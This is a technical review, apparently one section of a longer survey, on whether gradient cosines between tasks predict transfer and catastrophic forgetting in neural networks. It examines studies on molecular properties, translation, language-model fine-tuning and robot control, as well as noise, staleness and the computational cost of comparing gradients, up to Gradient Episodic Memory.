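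Their tasks also differ from Ibrahim's in that the two teachers combine their features with opposite signs, so at c = 1 the correct outputs for task 2 are the exact negatives of those for task 1. That was the worst case in the resistor network, but it does little harm here because the student has separate output weights for each task and can flip the sign there. The gradient that reaches the shared layer passes through those output weights. If the new ones are still small, reversing their signs reverses the gradient, which changes the sign of its cosine with the old task's gradient. A cosine measured before a new task's output weights are trained may therefore depend more on their starting values than on the tasks.

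The choice of which hidden units to freeze affected forgetting more than task similarity did. Marchetta and colleagues froze the units with the largest output weights for task 1 and let the adapter change only the others. This flattened most of the hump, and in the long runs it made forgetting nearly independent of c. Freezing the least important units instead caused more forgetting than plain LoRA. Masking also helped on handwritten digits and in a deeper network trained on CIFAR-100, but those experiments compared training methods and did not vary similarity. The researchers warn against applying the model's numbers to large networks.

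In *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021) separately varied how much two tasks' inputs overlapped and how closely their input-output rules agreed, the same distinction that Hiratani later drew. Their linear network forgot least when the inputs overlapped little and the rules agreed closely. As training on the second task continued, the error on the first rose sharply and then partly fell, so the amount of forgetting depends on when it is measured.

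Some experiments find no hump. Cao and colleagues made a later task less similar to the first by giving it more classes that the first task did not have, and placed four other tasks between the two. Forgetting rose with the number of new classes. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports nearly the reverse of a hump at two of three levels of task complexity. Average forgetting roughly halved as tasks became less similar, then rose again for the most different tasks. At the third level, similarity had no visible effect, but the range of similarities was narrow.

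None of these experiments used a large language model, and it is unclear where real language tasks would fall on the similarity scales they used. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026), which studies learning from examples in a prompt without weight changes, suggests that large models represent different language tasks in nearly perpendicular directions. If so, much of the range tested in these experiments would rarely occur in practice. The fairly high gradient cosines that *Geometry Conflict* found in Qwen3 models suggest that language tasks can be more similar, although gradients and representations are different.

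### More transfer without less interference

Performance on a task after joint training reflects gains on some examples and losses on others. Zhang, Hayes and Kanan (2021) counted the two separately in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, training one network on a single image collection and another on two collections at once. Transfer was the share of images the single-collection network got wrong that the joint network got right, and interference was the share the single-collection network got right that the joint network got wrong.

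They used three image datasets, CIFAR-100, MiniPlaces and Tiny-ImageNet, and gave each 100 classes and the same number of images. They trained networks of four sizes, from 29,000 to 1.8 million parameters. To measure similarity, they ran the same images through networks trained on different datasets and compared the internal representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, CIFAR-100 and MiniPlaces were the least similar pair, scoring 0.37 to 0.42 depending on network size, and CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet were the most similar, scoring 0.43 to 0.52.

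When both collections counted equally in the loss, the more similar partner gave more transfer at every network size, and usually less interference. When the weight of each task's loss was instead adjusted during training, as in many systems, the more similar partner still gave more transfer, except in some of the smaller networks, but similarity was no longer linked to interference. MiniPlaces did better with its more similar partner, while Tiny-ImageNet did better with its less similar one. In the largest network, the choice of partner hardly affected interference.

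Three pairs with such close similarity scores are weak evidence for a dose-response curve. The two scores also have no natural zero, since two networks trained on the same images from different random starts will give different outputs for some of them. A measure of similarity could also predict the gains from sharing parameters better than the losses, and in continual learning the losses on earlier tasks are usually the bigger concern.

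### Gradient cosines and molecular properties

The most direct test of whether gradient cosines recover known relations between tasks is by Zhang and Cheng, who compared the cosines with label correlations, meaning the correlations between measured properties of molecules. Their network had about 500,000 parameters, with a shared encoder and a small separate output network for each property, and they computed the cosines on the encoder alone. In all seven datasets, pairs of properties with higher cosines tended to have higher label correlations.

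| Data | Tasks | Task pairs | Shared compounds | Correlation of cosine with label correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity tests (Tox21) | 12 | 66 | 100% | 0.65 |
| Toxicity tests (ToxCast) | 17 | 136 | about 80% | 0.86 |
| Drug side effects (SIDER) | 27 | 351 | 100% | 0.94 |
| Toxicity and uptake of drugs | 16 | 120 | 100% | 0.61 |
| Inhibition of kinases | 21 | 210 | about 20% | 0.67 |
| Inhibition of JAK kinases only | 4 | 6 | about 50% | 0.92 |
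| Quantum properties (QM9) | 12 | 66 | 100% | 0.70 |

The cosines were small. In the side-effect data, even the most aligned pair, liver and digestive disorders, had a cosine of only 0.142, with a label correlation of 0.312. The study supports ranking pairs by cosine, but any threshold would have to suit the particular network. The ranking also depended on the architecture. Rankings from three networks that learned their own representation of the molecules agreed fairly well (0.71 to 0.81), but they agreed much less with the ranking from a network that received a fixed list of chemical features (0.38 to 0.46).

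The cosines and the label correlations come from the same labels, so they might agree partly for that reason. Zhang and Cheng therefore built eight artificial tasks from ten molecular features and chose how the tasks were related. The cosines had a correlation of 0.63 with the designed relations.

They also tested whether the cosine predicts the benefit of joint training. For each of the 66 pairs of Tox21 tasks, they trained two separate networks and one joint network. They measured the benefit as the joint network's AUC minus the separate networks' AUC, averaged over the two tasks. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The correlation between this benefit and the gradient cosine was 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. This is the strongest evidence in the study for using gradients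 to decide what to share, but every pair shared all its compounds, the tasks were trained together and not in sequence, and averaging over the two tasks hides cases where one gains at the other's expense.

Grouping tasks by cosine and training one network per group also beat random grouping. The average AUC was 74.2% against 72.8% with two groups, 76.1% against 73.4% with three, and 78.3% against 74.1% with four. Zhang and Cheng summarise the gain as 3 to 4% and give the three-group gain as 3.7 points, but the scores they list differ by 2.7. Random grouping is a weak baseline. Grouping by label correlation would have been a stronger one, and where tasks share most of their compounds it needs only the labels and no training.

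### Tasks that share no examples

To find their 30% threshold, Zhang and Cheng removed labels from complete data and recomputed the cosines and the label correlations at each level of overlap. The correlation between the cosines and the label correlations was 0.79 with all compounds shared, 0.70 with 50% shared, 0.53 with 40%, 0.25 with 30%, 0.22 with 20% and 0.15 with 10%.

The drop is real, but 30% may not be a general threshold. With 66 pairs, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 0.33 to 0.68 around the value at 40% and 0.01 to 0.46 around the one at 30%, so the fall could be more gradual than it looks. It's also unclear which data the figures describe. The text attributes them to the side-effect data, but those have 351 pairs and gave 0.94 with all compounds shared.

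More importantly, the benchmark became less reliable along with the gradients. The researchers computed each label correlation only from the compounds that two tasks still shared, and at 10% overlap 14 of the 66 pairs shared too few to use. They estimate that half of the decline came from unstable label correlations and half from the gradients. Since they still had the labels they removed, they could have kept the correlations from the complete data as the benchmark and isolated the effect on the gradients.

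Their proposition says that gradients carry no information when tasks share no examples, because gradients computed on separate samples are statistically independent for given weights. The sampling noise is independent, but the relation between the tasks is in the average gradients, which the noise does not remove. *OpenGNS* (2026), a dataset of gradient noise measurements, gives the standard result that a gradient computed on a batch of B examples equals the true gradient on average, with a variance that shrinks as 1/B.

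It follows that for tasks A and B with true gradients g_A and g_B, the dot product of gradients measured on separate samples averages exactly g_A · g_B. If both tasks use the same n examples, the average is

g_A · g_B + s/n

where s measures how far the two tasks' gradients for a single example deviate together from their averages. Sharing examples adds information of a different kind, about whether the tasks make related errors on the same inputs.

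An extreme case shows when this extra term matters. Suppose a linear model with shared weights has learned everything the inputs reveal about two properties, so both true gradients are zero. The remaining errors have a correlation of 0.6 because of a cause missing from the inputs. The gradient cosine will then average about 0.6 with shared examples and zero with separate ones. In this case the proposition holds. Zhang and Cheng averaged their cosines over the last fifth of training, when the true gradients were probably short, and used batches of 32 compounds, so the shared term may have accounted for much of the cosines they measured. That would explain why overlap mattered so much in their experiment, but it would not make overlap necessary in general.

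Federated learning provides a counterexample to the general claim. In this setting, many devices train one model, each on its own private data, and a server combines their updates. Sattler, Müller and Samek (2019), in *Clustered Federated Learning*, wanted to find out which devices had data from the same distribution without looking at the data. They trained the joint model until its average gradient was zero. If the devices belong to two groups that need different models, the groups' gradients must then cancel out, so they point in opposite directions. Without noise, the cosine between two devices' gradients is 1 if the devices are in the same group and −1 if they are in different groups.

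When the gradients are noisy, the method still provably separates two groups as long as the error in each device's gradient is shorter than about 0.71 times the true gradient. In simulations with only 100 parameters and more than ten groups, it almost always worked even when the errors were longer than the gradients. The cosine identifies the groups even though the devices share no examples. Here it detects whether tasks are the same or different, which is easier than grading how closely they are related. If one model suits every device, all the true gradients become zero and the cosines are meaningless, so Sattler and colleagues split the devices only when the average gradient is short and at least one device's own gradient is long.

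The kinase data in Zhang and Cheng's own study are also hard to reconcile with a 30% threshold. Kinases are enzymes that many cancer drugs block. In these data the tasks shared about 20% of their compounds on average, yet the correlation was 0.67. The researchers reply that the overlap ranged from 5% to 60% and that pairs with a high overlap produced the result. They may be right, but they report a separate figure only for the JAK family, which has six pairs. The correlation among pairs below 30% would show whether their explanation holds.

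Whether this is a threshold or a noise problem matters a great deal for continual learning, because a new task usually shares no examples with earlier ones. If the proposition were correct, comparing gradients would be useless for deciding which earlier task's parameters to reuse. But the one-step calculation behind the method doesn't assume shared examples, because the effect of an update for task B on task A's loss depends on A's gradient on A's data and B's gradient on B's data.

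A cosine that reflects differences in inputs can still be useful. Suppose a linear model must predict the sum of two inputs. The second input is always zero in task A, and the first is always zero in task B. Both tasks follow the same rule, but their gradients are perpendicular, so the cosine is 0. This wouldn't help a chemist find out whether two properties have a common cause, but a designer deciding whether to share parameters could correctly conclude that training on B doesn't affect performance on A.

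The remaining difficulty is noise, mostly in the earlier task's gradient, because the designer may have kept only a few examples from that task. Suppose again that two tasks have identical true gradients and that the noise in a single example's gradient is three times as long as the true gradient, but that the new task's gradient is accurate. The cosine is then about 0.3 with one stored example from the old task and about 0.7 with nine. If the network has already learned the old task well, so that its true gradient is only a tenth as long but the noise is unchanged, reaching 0.7 takes 900 stored examples.

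## Measurements of gradient alignment in trained models

Researchers have also measured gradient cosines in networks trained for practical purposes, such as translation, question answering and robot control, and compared them with the networks' performance. Two of these studies support comparing gradients. In one, tasks with aligned gradients trained better together, and in the other, most forgetting occurred where gradients opposed each other most strongly. In three others, gradient conflict hardly predicted test performance. In several networks, the cosines were so close to zero that their signs were largely noise.

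### Translation between many languages

Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Vaccine*, trained translation models with 375 million parameters on more than 8 billion sentence pairs. The data paired each of 25 languages with English, and each direction of translation counted as a task. Every 1,000 training steps, they computed each task's gradient on the same 3,000 sentences, available in all 25 languages, and then the cosine between each pair of gradients. Because the sentences had the same meanings in every language, differences in subject matter could not lower the cosines.

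The cosines grouped languages by family. European languages formed one large cluster with a smaller Slavic one inside it, and similarity to Western European languages fell gradually from West Slavic to South Slavic to East Slavic. Gradients were less similar for translation out of English than for translation into it, and earlier work had found that translation out of English benefits less from joint training. In the most direct test, each model learned English–French and one other language pair, such as English–Spanish or English–Hindi. The higher the cosine between the two tasks, the better the model translated English into French, as measured by BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches human ones.

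The same ranking might have been predictable from language families alone, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether the cosine added any information. A single average cosine per pair of tasks also hides differences between layers and changes during training. Between English–French and English–Hindi, the cosine went from positive to negative during training in the first layer of the decoder, which writes the translation, and from negative to positive in the first layer of the encoder, which reads the source sentence.

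In a smaller experiment with four languages, joint training lowered the BLEU score for English–French, which had plenty of data, from 41.80 to 37.24 and raised the score for English–Hindi, which had little, from 5.77 to 13.69. These opposite effects show again that a symmetric score is not enough. Wang and colleagues then developed a training method that moves conflicting or unusually dissimilar gradients towards a target cosine. One version raised the average score for translating out of English from 22.48 to 22.99, compared with 22.65 for an older method that only removes negative cosines.

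### Forgetting one question at a time

Yang and colleagues, in their work on Collaborative Parameter Learning, tested five language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned each model on the questions it got wrong and counted the questions it forgot, meaning those it answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. For each question a model initially answered correctly, they computed the dot product between that question's gradient and the gradient of the fine-tuning data.

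Qwen2.5 7B initially answered 1,101 of 1,555 questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and later got 193 of those 1,101 wrong. Yang and colleagues ranked the initially correct questions that had a negative dot product by the size of that product. The model later got 36.0% of the third with the most negative values wrong, compared with 0.9% of the third with values closest to zero.

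| Model and test | Questions known | With negative dot product (approx.) | Forgotten in total | Forgotten in most negative third | Forgotten in least negative third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 1,101 | 1,000 | 193 | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 877 | 840 | 188 | 48.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, medical exam questions | 568 | 540 | 264 | 62.8% | 20.6% |
| LLaMA3.2 3B, medical exam questions | 764 | 760 | 101 | 12.6% | 11.1% |

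The most negative third did worse in all 20 combinations of model and test, although the gap almost disappears in the last row of the table. Yang and colleagues label the two groups "Sim" and "Dissim", but both contain only questions whose dot product was negative. The comparison therefore shows that the size of a negative dot product matters, but not whether questions with a positive one are safer.

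The sign of the dot product was nearly useless here for predicting forgetting. About 1,000 of the 1,101 known questions had a negative dot product, so a rule based on the sign would have flagged nine in ten of them, but the model forgot fewer than one in five. The count of 1,000 is inferred from the most negative third, where 120 forgotten questions made up 36.0% of the total, implying about 333 questions in each third.

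The link between the size of the dot product and forgetting may come partly from gradient length. A question the model answers correctly but with low confidence has a higher loss and usually a longer gradient, which makes its dot product larger in magnitude. A smaller change to the parameters can also make such an answer wrong. The most negative third may therefore consist largely of questions the model barely knew, and ranking by loss alone might have found many of the same ones. Repeating the analysis with cosines, which ignore length, would help separate the effect of gradient length from that of direction.

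Yang and colleagues also tested the link by updating only the parameters whose terms in the dot product were positive. In Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, these were 49.6% of parameters, and their terms added up to +710, while the terms of the other 50.4% added up to −1,242. The model forgot none of the known questions and learned 189 of the 454 new ones, compared with 127 under ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than the ranking, because forgetting disappeared once the researchers removed the opposing part of the update.

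However, the method computed those terms from the same questions later used to measure forgetting. When it had access to only some of the known questions, it reduced forgetting by 59% to 82% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The terms also change as the model learns. Training on MMLU reduced the number of parameters with positive terms for MMLU by 12% and increased the number with positive terms for the three other tests by 13% to 21%, so a comparison made before training can soon be out of date.

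### Conflict without negative transfer

In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether conflicting gradients explain negative transfer in image recognition. They used DomainNet, a collection of images that shows the same kinds of object in different styles, and treated each style as a task. The target task was either paintings or quick sketches, and all the other styles combined were the auxiliary task. Starting each time from the same half-trained network, they took one training step on the target loss plus λ times the auxiliary loss. They compared the cosine between the target and auxiliary gradients with the transfer gain, which is the accuracy on held-out target images with the auxiliary task minus the accuracy without it.

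Gradient alignment and negative transfer were not strongly correlated, and negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients were closely aligned. This is consistent with the one-step calculation, in which the sign of the dot product determines whether a small step helps, because that calculation gives the change in loss on the same data that the gradients came from. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy on images outside the training set, and a step can lower the training loss while making the network worse on new images.

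Jiang and colleagues again found conflict without harm when they replaced the auxiliary task with weight decay, a standard technique that adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. The penalty's gradient often conflicts with the task's gradient, because fitting the training data tends to require larger weights. The penalty slows the fall in the training loss, but it can also stop the network from memorising details of the training images, which improves its accuracy on new ones. A rule that dropped every conflicting gradient would therefore sometimes drop useful regularisation.

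They propose instead that negative transfer occurs because the auxiliary data pull the training data away from the data on which the target task is tested. They estimated this gap from the network's average confidence on the test images, taking lower confidence to mean a larger gap. For paintings, adding a little auxiliary data narrowed the gap and raised accuracy, but adding more widened it and lowered accuracy. For sketches, any amount widened the gap and lowered accuracy. The cosine between the gradients does not depend on λ, so it could not have been used on its own to choose how much auxiliary data to use for paintings. Their training method instead trains one copy of the network on the target task alone and another on both tasks for a while, then merges the copies in whatever proportion works best on held-out target data.

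Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, trained the language model T5 on two collections of nine language tasks each and measured the average cosine between the tasks' gradients in the encoder. One version had a separate output module for each task, and another used a single decoder for all tasks. In both versions, the average cosine followed a similar path, noisy at first and then settling at a lower level.

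Mueller and colleagues conclude that transfer was also similar in the two versions, but this does not seem to match the scores they list for the GLUE collection. Joint training lowered the average over its nine tasks from 77.1 to 76.2 with separate output modules and raised it from 74.5 to 75.5 with the shared decoder. They report a loss of about two points for both because the averages they print for the separately trained models do not match the listed scores. The corrected figures strengthen their wider point that the average cosine was "rarely predictive of negative transfer", since similar cosines went with a small loss in one version and a small gain in the other. Results also differed between tasks in the same network. With the shared decoder, the score for judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 59.3 to 68.5 on the small RTE dataset and fell from 80.6 to 79.0 on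 the large MNLI dataset.

In another experiment, they removed the short prompt that identifies the task. By the end of training, the gradients conflicted slightly less than before, but the scores were the worst of the three prompt setups they compared. For example, the score on the GLUE task of judging how similar two sentences are fell from 67.9 to 48.2. Without prompts, the model probably could not tell the tasks apart and treated them more alike. So high alignment can mean that a network is confusing two tasks.

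This study's evidence is narrower than its conclusion suggests. It compares one average cosine per network across a handful of networks, and it doesn't test whether the task pairs with the lowest cosines were the ones that harmed each other. Zhang and Cheng ran that test on molecular properties and found a fairly strong link.

### Lower training loss and better generalisation

A network generalises well if it does well on new data from the same source as its training data. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) examined how much generalisation can differ between networks with the same training loss. They trained networks on one task or on several, and at each epoch (one pass through the data) they compared test accuracy at the same level of training loss. If joint training affected a task only by making its loss harder to reduce,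 networks with equal training loss should have had equal test accuracy.

On a small clothing-recognition task, joint training with more data of the same kind raised accuracy at a given training loss, and joint training with randomly labelled images lowered it. Both differences appeared while the loss was still over a thousand times its final value. The same pattern held for tasks from four other datasets, of small photographs, faces, street scenes and language. What the network learned from the other task therefore affected its accuracy early in training, in a way that wasn't visible in the training loss.

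To study the effect of gradient conflict, Mueller and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each. They trained each of three target tasks with randomly chosen sets of other tasks, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks, and computed the cosine between the target's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, averaged over 200 batches. A lower cosine went with a more sharply curved loss and noisier gradients, so conflict did affect training, but the cosine had very little correlation with the target's test accuracy. For the task of recognising fish, the set with the lowest cosine gave the best accuracy.

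The number of tasks may explain part of this result. The sum includes the target's gradient, so the cosine between them falls as more tasks are added, even if no two tasks conflict. For K perpendicular gradients of equal length, the cosine is 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two tasks, 0.45 for five and 0.22 for twenty. The largest sets therefore tend to have the lowest cosines, and they also contain the most training images, which may help the network learn general features. The experiment shows that a low value on this measure is no reason to expect poor accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about the cosine between two individual tasks.

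The gap between training loss and generalisation suggests measuring g_A on held-out data. The one-step calculation works for any loss, so if g_A comes from examples of task A that the network has not trained on, −η(g_A · g_B) estimates how a step on B changes A's loss on new data. Wang and colleagues measured their cosines on a separate evaluation set, which may be one reason those cosines tracked translation quality. Using held-out data does not solve the problem of weight decay, which works over many steps, but it removes one source of error without extra computation.

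The three critical studies are strong evidence against using the gradient cosine to predict how much a new task will gain from sharing, but weaker evidence against using it to predict forgetting, where the main difficulty is curvature. All three used joint training, where the target task keeps training on its own data and can repair most of the damage that another task does to its training loss. The remaining effect is mainly on generalisation, which the gradients of the training loss do not capture. In continual learning, nothing repairs the damage, so the old task's training loss rises, often by a large factor, and its test accuracy falls.

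### Why cosines in large networks are near zero

Many measured cosines in large networks are close to zero, partly because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. If the axes are rotated so that one of two random unit vectors in d dimensions lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. This is 0.1 for 100 parameters, 0.001 for a million and about 0.00005 for the 375 million parameters of the translation model. The gradients of two unrelated tasks will therefore usually have a cosine near zero, and it will be negative about half the time.

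The figure of 1/√d is a lower limit on the fluctuations because it assumes that gradients spread evenly over all directions, while real gradients are concentrated in far fewer. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) trained a small network to predict three properties of alloys and computed the cosines between the tasks' gradients throughout training. The tasks shared roughly 20,000 parameters, which gives a 1/√d of about 0.007, but the cosines varied by 0.019 to 0.028. If this is the variation between training steps, the gradients fluctuated like random vectors with only about 1,300 to 2,800 dimensions.

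Batch noise shrinks the cosines further. If the noise in a single example's gradient is ρ times as long as the true gradient, and both tasks average over n examples, the measured cosine is on average about n/(n + ρ²) times the true one. With ρ = 30 and 64 examples per task, two tasks with a true cosine of 0.3 would have a measured cosine of about 0.02. In a network with a million parameters and evenly spread noise, 0.02 would be 20 times the size of random fluctuations, so the measured cosine would reliably have the right sign, though it would be far too small. In a network that behaves like Kang's, 0.02 would be indistinguishable from zero.

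A near-zero cosine can therefore mean that the tasks are unrelated, that they are related but the batches were too small to show it, or that the network has already learned both tasks and their true gradients are now too short to stand out from the noise. Measuring the cosine again with larger batches separates the first case from the other two, because the noise shrinks and a true value of zero stays at zero.

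Cosines in large models are not always small. *Beyond Forgetting* reports gradients for the language model Qwen3-4B as it learned ten algorithmic puzzles in turn through reinforcement learning. The average cosine was 0.345, and 37 of the 45 pairs of puzzles had positive cosines. The paper also compares these ten tasks with six algebra tasks, using only the model's last two blocks and output layer, which contain about 202 million parameters. The average cosine over the 60 puzzle-algebra pairs was −0.01. The researchers collected the two sets of gradients separately, and if the model's weights had already diverged between the two runs, the near-zero average would be weak evidence about whether a step on algebra helps with puzzles.

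Common features of the tasks could account for much of the high alignment within a group. The puzzles all ask the model to reason in text and put the answer between the same markers, so a model still learning to finish its answers in that form would get similar gradients from every task. In a puzzle about measuring water with jugs, the untrained model found the right solution, then kept rechecking it until it ran out of space without giving an answer. Learning to stop and answer would help on all ten tasks, whatever reasoning they require.

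### Near-zero and positive cosines compared with outcomes

In Kang's alloy network, sharing parameters helped one task and hurt two, although the average gradient cosines between all three were near zero. The tasks were to predict electrical resistivity, hardness and whether an alloy can form a glass. The average cosine was −0.0002 between resistivity and hardness, and 0.002 for each of the other two pairs. Compared with separate networks, the shared one explained less of the variation in resistivity (84% against 90%) and hardness (69% against 83%), but it found more of the alloys that can form a glass (72% against 62%).

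Kang reads the value of −0.0002 as slight conflict that fits the losses, but with a spread of 0.028, it fits equally well with no relation between the tasks. The paper's abstract also gives angles of 66° to 75° between the gradients, which would mean cosines of 0.26 to 0.41. The amounts of training data explain the losses better. Resistivity was measured for 52,388 alloys and hardness for only 800. For the same two tasks, the shared network explained 67% of the variation in hardness with all the resistivity data and 87% when Kang cut that data to 5,000 alloys.

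The imbalance could also make the cosines uninformative. A random batch of 32 alloys would contain on average 0.5 alloys with a hardness value, and about 60% of batches would contain none. If Kang computed the task gradients on such batches, most of the hardness gradients were missing or came from one example.

Small cosines can still matter when one gradient is much longer than the other. Suppose the resistivity gradient is 50 times as long as the hardness gradient and the cosine between them is −0.02. A joint step then leaves the hardness loss unchanged, because the resistivity part raises it as much as the hardness part lowers it. This may be why gradient surgery, an existing technique that removes the conflicting part of each gradient, raised the share of hardness variation explained from 76% to 86% in Kang's network while lowering the share for resistivity from 87% to 85%. Detecting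 this effect requires the lengths of the gradients as well as their cosine.

Positive cosines did not guarantee good outcomes either. In *Beyond Forgetting*, a vision-language model learned three sequences of visual puzzles. In runs that also replayed earlier questions, every measured cosine between different tasks was positive, even across sequences. By the end of those runs, accuracy on earlier tasks had changed by −18.0 points in the first sequence, −4.6 in the second and +3.4 in the third. In the algorithmic text sequence, where 8 of 45 pairs had negative cosines, plain sequential training raised accuracy on earlier tasks by 1.6 points. The visual test sets had only about 35 to 70 questions per task, so a few questions could account for the smaller changes. The 18-point drop is harder to attribute to chance, and a rule based on the sign of the cosine would have predicted no forgetting.

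### What the sign of a small cosine means

The largest set of measurements is in *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, where a frozen robot-control model proposes actions and one small network, shared by 112 tasks, corrects them. The average cosine between task gradients over all 6,216 pairs of tasks was −0.00019, and 49.5% of pairs were negative. A rule that separates tasks with negative cosines would have separated about half of all pairs. The shared network still raised average success on the 112 tasks from 19% to 94%, and it caused failure in only about 1 in 40 of the attempts that the frozen model would have completed by itself.

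How close to zero an average cosine is has to be judged against the number of tasks. If n gradients have equal length, the average cosine between them cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), where they cancel out completely. For 112 tasks this limit is −0.009, so the average of −0.00019 is about 2% of the way to complete cancellation. The researchers checked this directly by comparing the length of the sum of all the gradients with the length it would have if they were perpendicular. For the network that outputs the corrections, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.07 across three versions of the training method. For one part of the loss, the average cosine was only 0.05 to 0.06, but the ratio was about 2.4 to 2.6, because small cosines of the same sign add up when there are many tasks.

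The signs of the cosines for individual task pairs were partly reproducible. The researchers measured every cosine four times on fresh data and counted the pairs that had the same sign each time. If each sign were random, with positive and negative equally likely, one pair in eight would have four matching signs, or about 777 of the 6,216. The researchers found 1,490, split evenly between positive and negative. Shuffling the tasks between repeats, which keeps everything else about the data the same, gave averages of 382 negative and 394 positive pairs, almost exactly the chance level.

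If every pair were equally consistent, a single measurement would give a pair's usual sign about 69% of the time. Alternatively, about 13% of the pairs could have a fixed sign while the rest flip at random. In both cases, a designer who relied on the sign of one measured cosine would often be acting on chance. Requiring the same sign in four independent measurements removes most of these mistakes, but here it also leaves three-quarters of the pairs without a decision.

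The sign of a cosine can be certain even when the cosine is too small to matter. A step on task B changes task A's loss by cos(g_A, g_B) times as much as an equally long step along A's own gradient would. A cosine of −0.001 therefore means that a step on B undoes one thousandth of the progress made by an equally long step on A. If the gradients stayed the same throughout, 25,000 steps on B would undo about 25 steps on A.

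The same robot experiments show that this estimate can be far from the truth. The researchers took the version of the network whose average cosine was −0.00019 and trained it for 25,000 more updates on a single new task, without replaying any of the old ones. They did this with two new tasks from the same collection, and average success on 16 of the old tasks fell from about 87% to 5%. Freezing the part of the network that processes the camera images did not prevent the loss, so changes to the part that outputs the corrections were enough to cause it. The researchers had not measured cosines for the two new tasks, but unless these were very different from the cosines of the 6,216 pairs they had measured, a first-order estimate would have predicted almost no forgetting.

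## The cost of comparing a new task with many earlier ones

The work of computing gradient cosines grows with the number of earlier tasks. Each gradient requires a forward pass, which runs examples through the network, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to each parameter. Comparing a new task with N earlier ones at the current weights requires one gradient for the new task and one for each earlier task, so every check requires N extra backward passes.

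The total computation depends on how often the designer compares the new task with the earlier ones. Suppose there are 100 earlier tasks and each backward pass uses a batch as large as a training batch. One comparison with all of them takes as much computation as 100 training steps, which is minor if training takes thousands. Comparing at every step makes training take about 101 times as much computation. The computation for a whole sequence of tasks grows with the square of its length, because later tasks have more predecessors. With a comparison at every step, a sequence of 20 tasks needs 9.5 extra backward passes per step on average, and a sequence of 100 needs 49.5.

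A reliable check may also need much more than one batch per task. In the earlier noise example, it took 900 stored examples from a well-learned old task to get a cosine of 0.7 when the true value was 1. With 100 such tasks, one check would process 90,000 examples. TRACE, a benchmark of eight language tasks that Qian and colleagues used to test TreeLoRA, has 5,000 training examples per task, so this check would process as many examples as 18 passes through a new task's training data. The LoRA baselines in their experiments trained for three to seven passes.

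### Stored gradients go stale

The designer could instead compute each task's gradient once, when its training ends, and store it. Later comparisons would need no extra backward passes or old examples. But a gradient describes the loss only at the weights where it was computed, and the network's weights keep changing.

In the toy network from the first section, the cosine between the gradients of tasks A and B is 1 at the origin and −1 at (0.9, 1.2). If the designer stores A's gradient computed at the origin and training then moves the parameters to (0.9, 1.2), the stored gradient still has a cosine of 1 with B's gradient at the new point.

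Continual learning makes this worse, because the natural time to store task A's gradient is just after the network has learned A. The true gradient is then close to zero, so the stored vector is mostly noise. As later training moves the weights by δ, A's gradient grows to roughly H_A δ, where H_A is the Hessian of A's loss, but the stored vector does not include this change.

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) avoids the vanishing gradient by storing gradients of the network's outputs, which do not shrink to zero when the loss does. It then removes from each new update any part that lies along them. This still protects earlier tasks only near the parameters where the gradients were computed. The full method also needs one gradient for every output on every example, or 10,000 gradients for a task with 1,000 examples and 10 classes. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023)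 calls storing them all prohibitive in deep learning.

Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, measured the storage for a network with only about 620,000 parameters. Orthogonal gradient descent took 4,367 MB after three tasks and 7,278 MB after five. Their method took about 155 MB both times, because it skips gradients that resemble stored ones and keeps at most 200. It also compares each new gradient with only a random sample of the stored ones, and accepts the update unchanged if the highest cosine in the sample is above a threshold. They argue that sampling makes the rule cautious, since a sample can only underestimate the highest cosine. However, a gradient that closely matches one stored gradient can still have a strongly negative cosine with another. Sampling is also a poor way to find the most similar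 earlier task, because a random 10 out of 100 will include it only one time in ten.

### One constraint per earlier task

Gradient Episodic Memory, or GEM, pays for fresh gradients at every step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, keep some examples from each task and recompute every earlier task's gradient g_k on them at the current weights. If the new gradient g has a non-negative dot product with all of them, the network uses it unchanged. Otherwise GEM replaces it with the closest vector g̃ that meets every constraint:

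minimise ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to g̃ · g_k ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. In this form it has one unknown for every parameter in the network. An equivalent form has one unknown for every earlier task, a weight v_k that is zero or positive, and the solution is

g̃ = g + v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + v_N g_N

For example, if g = (1, −1) and the only earlier gradient is (0, 1), the dot product is −1. The solution is v₁ = 1, which gives g̃ = (1, 0). A step along this vector leaves the earlier task's loss unchanged to first order.

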